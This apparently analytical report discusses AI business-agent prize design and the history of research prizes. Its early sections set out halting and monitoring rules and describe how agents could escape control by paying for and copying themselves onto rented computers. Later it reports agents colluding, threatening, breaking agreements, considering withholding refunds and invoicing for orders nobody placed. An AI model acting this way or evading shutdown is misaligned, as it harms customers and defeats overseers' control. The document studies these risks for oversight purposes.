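Card limits and mail filters don't count as steering if the organiser sets them before the start and applies them to every entrant, but human review does. At Andon Labs, a reviewer stopped an agent from asking MIT to license its algorithms to a vending business. One such veto matters little, but a reviewer who rejects twenty bad emails teaches the agent a good deal about what to write. In a scored run, the reviewer should only be able to approve each message or halt the run.

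The organiser must also fix the consequences of a halt in advance:

| Reason for the halt | What happens to the run | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bank or website fails | It resumes, with the lost time added | None |
| A complaint turns out to be false | It resumes, with the lost time added | None |
| The agent harms an outsider or breaks a rule | It ends | The whole starting balance counts as lost, plus the cost of repairing the harm |
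| The operator wants to cut a loss | It ends | The whole starting balance counts as lost |

When a run resumes, the agent should get the same short notice every time, without a reason, because a reason such as "we paused you over the invoices" would give it advice. False complaints must not count against an operator, or rivals will send them. An operator who reports real harm early should lose less than one who waits for the organiser to find it. Charging for the harm achieves this, because the harm grows with time. After a run ends, the organiser's staff can deliver or refund any open orders without affecting the result.

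Leaving halted runs out of the average would overstate the agent's performance. For example, if ten businesses start with $1,000 each, seven might each make a $200 profit while the organiser halts the other three for billing strangers. The average profit of the seven is $200, but if the halted three count as having lost their starting money, the average for all ten is a $160 loss, before any cost of repairing the harm.

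A stop button is only as good as the monitoring behind it. AISI shut everything down within an hour of its first alert, but the agents' behaviour had begun three days earlier. With a cap on messages, the organiser can work out the most that can go wrong:

messages before the stop ≤ hourly limit × (hours to notice + hours to stop)

An agent that sends 20 messages an hour will send 1,460 if the organiser takes three days to notice a problem and another hour to stop it. If the organiser notices within an hour, the agent will send at most 40. Software can do most of this monitoring. Andon Labs already uses other models to check its agents' messages while the agents work. It also runs a slower check of the full record later, because the live check covers too little context to show whether an agent is telling the truth.

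### Agents that can pay for themselves

Halting works only while somebody controls the agent's computer and money. Qu and colleagues describe how that control could slip away, in four levels. At level 1, a sponsor pays for everything, and the agent stops when the sponsor switches it off. At level 2, it earns enough to cover its own costs, but it still runs on a particular host or account that someone can close. A level 3 agent rents new computers and copies itself onto them. It survives if new copies appear faster than people can remove them:

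copies started per day > copies shut down per day

At level 4, the agent also rewrites its own strategies and code as websites and markets change. By then, it would keep running even if its operator lost interest or wanted it stopped.

Earning money is therefore a warning sign even if the business is harmless, because it removes one of the reasons an agent needs its operator. No agent in the open-market trials covered its costs, even excluding computing. But the costs an agent must cover are falling. Bottleneck Labs' agents each used about $400 of computing in 72 hours, while Qu and colleagues cite a model whose makers report running costs of around a dollar an hour, or $72 for the same period. An agent could reach level 2 because computing got cheaper, without getting any better at business.

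The case for testing agents' autonomy in the real world is that somebody will discover its extent anyway, and a trial that can be stopped is a better way to learn than an agent that nobody admits to owning. *My pitch for the AI Village* adds that people who watch agents work in public may understand what is coming a few months sooner. It also envisions a network of "self-funded public villages", which shows how closely a demonstration can resemble what it is meant to warn about.

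A public prize makes that problem worse. It would encourage many teams to build agents that support themselves, and even the losing teams would keep what they built. Some might later run their agents without caps or monitoring. Suleyman himself thought a pause would probably be needed first. However, businesses already have an enormous incentive to build agents that make money, so one more prize may add very little. This argument is convincing for skills like selling mugs, but less so for renting servers anonymously or staying online after a host has closed an account, since few honest customers want to pay for either.

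A challenge can measure whether an agent could support itself without letting it do so. The organiser controls the bank account, pays for the computing and compares the agent's revenue with its costs on paper. The agent may not hold its own cryptocurrency wallet, which no bank could freeze, or start copies of itself outside the organiser's machines. Under these rules, the challenge doesn't show whether the agent could manage its own survival, which is better tested in a simulation.

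Whether to publish the agent's code is a harder choice. Open code helped First Proof show that nobody was secretly helping, but anyone could use the code of an agent that reliably makes a profit, including people who want to raise money for crime. An organiser could publish the accounts and the list of halts, and let independent auditors inspect the winning code under a confidentiality agreement. Readers would then have to trust the auditors about whether humans secretly did some of the work.

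## How prizes changed the research they rewarded

A losing team's work in a contest sometimes outlasts the winner's. After the DARPA driving challenges, a sensor from a losing vehicle became standard equipment, and several competitors later started the self-driving car industry. Netflix never used the entry that won the $1 million Netflix Prize in 2009, but it did adopt two methods from the contest's first year.

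### From the desert to driverless taxis

Team DAD, a two-man team from California, came twelfth in the 2005 desert race. Its vehicle stopped after 26 miles, but it carried a new kind of laser scanner. Other teams mounted several separate lasers, and a bump could knock one out of line and make obstacles appear in the wrong place. David Hall of Team DAD fixed 64 lasers inside one platform that spun ten times a second. According to Scientific American, the scanner could detect a person-sized object up to 500 feet away. By 2007, Hall's company, Velodyne, was selling it for $75,000 (Buntz, 2025, *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*). Five of the six vehicles that finished DARPA's Urban Challenge that year used one.

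DARPA wanted the race to attract people it did not usually work with. Of the 195 teams that applied in 2005, 160 had not entered the year before. One group of high-school students measured their vehicle's movement by pointing a camera at the ground, as an optical mouse does. DARPA told Congress that it had since received many proposals from people who had never done business with it. It had a reason to present the race favorably, because it wanted to keep its power to award prizes, but the number of new teams supports its account.

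The race favoured complete, working vehicles over clever components. It didn't reward coping with pedestrians or traffic, because the desert had none. The result also didn't show which methods would last. Carnegie Mellon's detailed maps did not win it the race, yet many self-driving cars now rely on maps accurate to 5 or 10 centimetres. The economics differ because a company can use one map for thousands of cars, while Carnegie Mellon's editors prepared theirs for a single race.

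Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007, joined him. So did Anthony Levandowski, whose Berkeley team had built a driverless motorcycle for the desert races. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020, 15 years after Stanley's run. Buntz reports that Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by mid-2025.

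### How much of this the prize caused

Cars had driven themselves over long distances before Stanley's win, which Thrun called "truly the birth moment of the modern self-driving car". In 1995 a Mercedes from Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich travelled to Denmark and back, about 1,750 kilometres, and controlled itself for roughly 95 per cent of the way. Its longest stretch without human intervention was 158 kilometres. Stanley covered 212 kilometres on dirt roads with nobody on board, which was a harder test of autonomy. But the Mercedes drove among other cars on public motorways, which Stanley could not have done.

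Some of the European work was also used directly in the race. In 1998, Alberto Broggi's group at the University of Parma had sent a car around Italy that steered itself most of the way. In 2005 the group supplied the camera system for TerraMax, the truck that finished fifth.

The prize money was also a small part of what governments and companies spent on driverless vehicles. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, notes that the challenges made up a small share of DARPA's research in the area. For the 2007 race, DARPA gave 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance, from a $12 million fund, so that contest was partly an ordinary grant programme. Google spent about $1.1 billion on its driverless car project between 2009 and 2015, a figure revealed in a lawsuit against Uber.

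The prize probably sped up the development of driverless cars by gathering talented people around one problem and showing investors that it could be solved. The best vehicle in the first race covered 7 miles, and 19 months later five vehicles finished the course, which is good evidence that the contest focused the teams' effort. But there is no comparison case without the races, so nobody can say how many years they saved or whether Google would have hired a similar team anyway.

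### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent better than its own system did. It released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,000 unnamed customers had given to 17,770 films. It measured accuracy by the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

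Netflix's system had an error of 0.9525 stars, and a team had to reduce that to 0.8572 to win, which meant improving a typical prediction by less than a tenth of a star.

Netflix made its score hard to game. It held back 2.8 million ratings, and each team submitted predictions for all of them, at most once a day. Half of these ratings determined the public leaderboard and the other half determined the winner, but the teams didn't know which were which. A team that adjusted its entry to climb the leaderboard came no closer to winning unless its predictions also improved on the other half.

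Progress was fast at first. After a year, a team from AT&T called BellKor had improved on Netflix's system by 8.43 per cent by combining 107 sets of predictions. Combining helps when models make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out. The two best methods in BellKor's entry had errors of 0.8914 and 0.8990, and a blend of the two had an error of about 0.88. If their mistakes had been unrelated, a simple average would have cut the error to about 0.63. The two methods mostly made the same mistakes, so further gains required many more models.

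Reaching the Netflix Prize's target, a 10 per cent improvement in prediction accuracy, required larger teams. BellKor merged with an Austrian team in 2008 and reached 9.44 per cent, then merged with a Canadian pair in 2009 and passed 10 per cent that June, which gave the other teams 30 days to respond. Many of them merged into a team called The Ensemble, which finished ahead on the public leaderboard, by 10.10 per cent to 10.09. On the secret half of the test data, the two teams tied to four decimal places, and BellKor's group won because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

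Netflix never deployed the winning combination. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The company had deployed the two best methods from the first year, after adapting them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million. A blend of those two already beat the old system by about 7.5 per cent. By 2009 Netflix was also moving to streaming, where it could see what people watched and when they stopped watching.

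Netflix's 10 per cent threshold put most of the prize money on the least useful part of the work. The company paid $50,000 for the first 8.43 points of improvement and $1.05 million for the remaining 1.66.

The measure itself also fitted the company's purpose poorly. Suppose a customer would give three films 5, 4 and 1 stars:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | RMSE | Film it recommends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
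| Customer's real rating | 5 | 4 | 1 | | |
| System 1 predicts | 4.4 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 | B |
| System 2 predicts | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | A |

System 1 has less than half the error of System 2, but System 2 recommends the film that the customer would like best. The Netflix Prize would have gone to System 1 because it rewarded lower error. The Netflix teams did exactly what Netflix had asked, unlike the entrants who exploited loopholes to win the Loebner Prize with typing errors and whimsy. Even so, the last part of the improvement Netflix had asked for was of little value.

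In December 2006, a Netflix Prize entrant using the name Simon Funk published a simple way of describing each film and each customer with a short list of numbers, and variations on it became standard in recommendation software. But researchers identified some of the unnamed customers in the contest data by comparing their ratings with public film reviews, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit.

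### A century of farm machinery

We can't infer what prizes usually do from two famous contests, because people mostly retell stories of contests that produced something. Khan warns in *Inventing Prizes* that the standard historical examples may mislead for this reason.

Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied a much larger set of prizes, awarded by the Royal Agricultural Society of England at its yearly contests for farm machinery. The society announced the prizes a year ahead. Between 1839 and 1939 it received 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards. Brunt and colleagues sorted the entries into 12 types of technology and compared them with more than 900,000 British patents. They checked whether a type of machine attracted more entries and patents in the years when the society offered prizes for it.

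From 1856 to 1872 the society judged machines on a fixed three-year rotation: those for tilling and draining land one year, those for growing and harvesting crops the next, and those for preparing crops and animal feed in the third. This makes it less likely that the society chose fields because they were already advancing quickly. Inventors' good ideas are unlikely to have arrived on the same timetable, so a rise in patents in prize years is fairly good evidence that the prizes caused it.

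| What the society added | Change in entries, 1839–1939 | Change in patents, 1856–72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as much prize money | +7% | Less than +1% |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | +8% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +12% to +16% |

Over longer periods, Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents. During the rotation, an extra gold medal was also associated with a 23 per cent rise in patents that their owners later paid £50 to renew, which suggests that the prizes encouraged more than trivial inventions. The gold-medal figures are rough, however, because the society announced only 16 such medals in the century, often alongside cash, and some of the estimates weaken after accounting for the cash.

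Medals probably mattered because they helped sell machines. The average cash prize covered only about a third of the price of one winning machine, while the society's approval was excellent advertising. The judges also protected the value of that approval. In 1877 they tested machines for binding sheaves, decided that none worked well enough and withheld the gold medal. An improved machine by the American inventor Cyrus McCormick won it the following year.

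Prizes might only have moved inventors from one kind of machine to another. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas concluded in their 2011 working paper that this can't explain the increase in patents, but in the journal version (2012) they say more cautiously that it explains part of the increase. Inventors may also have held back a finished idea until its prize year, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were.

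Prizes from another British society attracted a different kind of inventor. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand awards from the Royal Society of Arts and finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually took out patents and ignored the prizes, partly because the society refused for many years to reward patented inventions.

### Two X Prizes

*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) examines a single contest, the Progressive Automotive X Prize. It offered $10 million for cars that could travel the equivalent of 100 miles on a gallon of fuel and, as MIT News notes, be manufactured on a commercial scale. More than 100 teams registered, and three shared the money in 2010, but none of the winning cars went into mass production.

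Murray and colleagues observed the contest, interviewed and surveyed participants, and compared their findings with economic theory. The organisers found it complicated to write a target, which theory tends to treat as given, and running the contest took a lot of judgement. The study is good evidence about how a prize works in practice, but it can't show that the prize caused any particular improvement in cars, because there was no similar group of inventors without a prize.

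Kay used interviews, questionnaires and documents to study the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for the first private crewed spacecraft to reach space twice in two weeks. The organiser chose a sum large enough to interest newcomers but too small to attract the big aerospace companies. Twenty-six teams from seven countries entered, but only three made any kind of test flight. The winner, Scaled Composites, spent about $30 million and was the only team that tried to claim the prize.

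Supporters of prizes often cite the total that all the teams spent, but spending is a cost, and counting it as a benefit makes a wasteful contest look better than a frugal one. Kay puts the total at more than $100 million and Scientific American quotes a little over $60 million, so teams spent six to ten dollars on research for each dollar of prize money. Some teams might have spent the money even without a prize. Kay chose three programmes widely regarded as successful, so the report is better evidence of why teams enter than of what an average prize achieves.

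The winning spacecraft led to a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic but, like the winning driverless cars, it was far from ready for service. Almost eight years after the winning flight, Smithsonian Magazine's *Everybody has won and all must have prizes* noted that no commercial passenger flight had taken place. The first came in 2023, nearly 19 years after the prize.

### Do AI laboratories train for business benchmarks?

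Laboratories use scores on business benchmarks as advertising, which gives them a reason to improve those scores. xAI cited Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and Google cited Vending-Bench 2 when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November.

An AI developer also has the means to train a model for a particular challenge. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, report that simulated tasks have become central to training. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such tasks in the following year. A simulated vending business scored by its bank balance would fit easily into this kind of training.

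Laboratories could train a model on Vending-Bench or a close copy, but there is no public proof that any has. The clearest signs of competition for scores come from other tests. Marie found that companies launching models in September 2026 often ran new tests on their own model but copied rivals' results from elsewhere, which makes it easy to give their own model the best settings. The tables published at these launches mostly covered coding and computer use.

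One result is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic was training closely for the vending test. In a chart from a 2026 Andon Labs talk (AI Engineer, 2026), Claude Fable 5 finished the simulated year with less money than the older Claude Opus 4.7. Yet Fable 5 was much better at freelance jobs than Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.7. If Anthropic had been training closely for the vending test, we would expect Fable 5 to have done better on it. But training against dishonesty could also have lowered its profits.

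Andon Labs could test for this kind of training by building a simulated launderette with the same tools and similar suppliers. If a model beats its rivals by a wide margin in vending but falls behind them in laundry, its vending score probably reflects training for the benchmark rather than a general ability to run a business.

### What a profit prize would encourage

A prize for profit would reward some abilities that AI agents need, such as keeping records, noticing late deliveries and remembering in month three what they promised in month one. Andon Labs puts a run of Vending-Bench 2 at about 2,000 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result), compared with about 75 for a typical coding test. To win, operators would have to make their agents dependable over much longer periods than most tests require.

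They would also select for whatever else makes money. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent 100 times and trains it on the 20 most profitable runs. The agent refused refunds in ten of the 100 runs, and because this saved money, eight of those ten are among the top 20. Runs with refused refunds then make up 40 per cent of the training material, compared with 10 per cent of all runs, although nobody asked for an agent that refuses refunds.

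Behaviour like this has already appeared in simulations. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports collusion, threats and broken agreements among agents told to maximise profit, especially when they competed with each other. A talk on AI Engineer described another case, in which Fable considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed. A laboratory that trained an agent on such runs might then enter it in a contest with real customers, where aggressive selling can look like Qwen's invoices for orders nobody had placed.

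A profit prize might also fail to attract the best agents. MIT News makes the case for prizes where the market undervalues an invention, such as a car that emits less carbon dioxide, but the market doesn't undervalue an agent that makes money. An operator whose agent could reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million would earn $9 million by running it ten times in private, and would have little reason to reveal it for a $1 million prize. The farm-machinery medals suggest that publicity might still attract start-ups looking for customers and investors.

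Those start-ups would probably tune their scaffolds to the contest. If an organiser announced a year ahead that agents would sell phone cases, operators could spend the year finding suppliers, testing designs and learning which advertisements work, then write what they learned into the scaffold. The Royal Agricultural Society wanted this kind of preparation because its aim was better reapers. An organiser who wants to know what an agent can do by itself should reveal the trade only after operators have handed over their scaffolds.

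The organiser can also check the winner afterwards by running it unchanged in a second trade, alongside the same model in a plain scaffold. If the winner beats the plain version by $5,000 selling phone cases but by only $400 selling garden tools, most of its advantage with phone cases came from knowledge of that trade that people had built into it.
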